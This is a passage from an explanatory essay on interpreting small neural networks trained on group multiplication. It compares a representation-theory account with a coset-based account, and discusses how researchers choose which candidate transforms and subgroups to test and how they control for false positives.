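A researcher can therefore list every candidate pattern before training a network. In the team's main network for $S_5$, two of the six non-trivial representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of 120 possible dimensions, the embeddings used only the 17 that belong to those two representations. When the researchers removed the larger representation's contribution from the neurons, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. They found the same kinds of pattern in networks for six other groups.

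The theory did not predict which representations a network would learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the simplest ones that would work, but networks often learned larger ones, and which ones they learned varied across 50 training runs. This matters little for a fixed list of tests, since a script can check every candidate.

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication, and its representations are the waves in the exponent. Anyone who had applied this framework to multiplication in 2023 would have chosen the right transform, a year before Furuta and colleagues published the flat spectrum. So choosing the right test did not require seeing a surprising result first.

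### Two explanations that pass the same tests

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way for $S_5$ and $S_6$ (the reorderings of six objects) but came to a different conclusion. They found the same representations in the spectra, but no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which only tracks whether a reordering is even or odd. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations, and they could not reproduce the rest.

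The team found its clue by plotting neurons' values before the step that sets negative values to zero. One neuron had only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole block of reorderings. The blocks were *cosets*, the equal-sized parts into which a subgroup divides the larger group containing it. The team then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ or all 1,455 subgroups of $S_6$. Over 99.2% of neurons matched at least one subgroup to some degree, most of them almost perfectly.

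Such a neuron can detect, though imperfectly, whether two reorderings together move the object in place 5 to place 1. It adds two numbers. One depends on where the first reordering moves that object, and the other depends on which place's object the second reordering moves to place 1. The numbers sum to zero exactly when these two places match. But the neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed.

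This suggests an intervention that distinguishes between the two explanations. If the networks detect sums of zero, replacing the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value should help, because negative sums would no longer give the same output as zero. The change reduced the average loss over 128 networks from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues see no reason the matrix explanation would predict this improvement.

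*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits later work by Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two descriptions. Jeong, Kim and Hwang also take planning further than anyone before them. They used only the group's multiplication table to calculate where a network's embedding should end up. For $S_5$, this was 16 dimensions out of 120. Networks confined to these dimensions from the start generalised after a median of 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted ones. Networks confined to 16 random dimensions could not even learn their training examples.

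They also calculated the highest accuracy a network could reach without the representations it needs. If its embedding encodes only whether each reordering is even or odd, for example, it can get at most 1 in 60 answers right. In 163 restricted set-ups covering 17 groups, no network exceeded the limit for its test examples. The predictions were precise, were fixed before training, and could easily have failed. But they concern only the information in the embedding, so a network could meet them all whether its neurons multiplied matrices or compared cosets.

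### Could the list include every known transform?

Networks this small need little computation. Reordering a table of 112 rows and transforming it takes a fraction of a second, and even the search through 1,455 subgroups was practical. But the 112 rows can be put in about 2 × 10¹⁸² orders, so a list can include only those that someone has a reason to try.

A small change in the task can call for a new one. Furuta and colleagues also trained a network on $ab + a + b$ and again found a dense spectrum. They point out that

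$$ab + a + b = (a+1)(b+1) - 1$$

so the task is multiplication with every number shifted by one. If the network treats it that way, its waves would be in the discrete logarithm of $a+1$. A list that contained only the logarithm of $a$ would probably miss them.

A longer list also produces more false positives. Comparing 128 neurons with 156 subgroups takes 19,968 comparisons, so if 1% of them looked good by chance, there would be about 200 spurious matches. Some descriptions also fit every neuron perfectly. For example, the smallest subgroup has only one element, so each of its cosets does too, and a neuron's value can't vary within a coset. That subgroup has to be left out.

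Controls can rule out most chance matches. A script could shuffle the numbers a few hundred times and record how concentrated the spectrum gets. Nguyen's jump from 0 to 496 neurons is far too large to be chance. Such controls don't help when a description fits for a good reason but the network works in another way, as with the circles in the pizza network and the representations in $S_5$. Telling the two explanations apart requires a test for which they imply different results, and a researcher needs to have both in mind to design one.

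Language tasks have no comparable list of transforms to test. The team that studied years could reuse path patching from the study of names because the technique assumes very little about what a component computes. But Jeong and colleagues note that their calculation is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure, and no one has described such structure in the choice between Mary and John.
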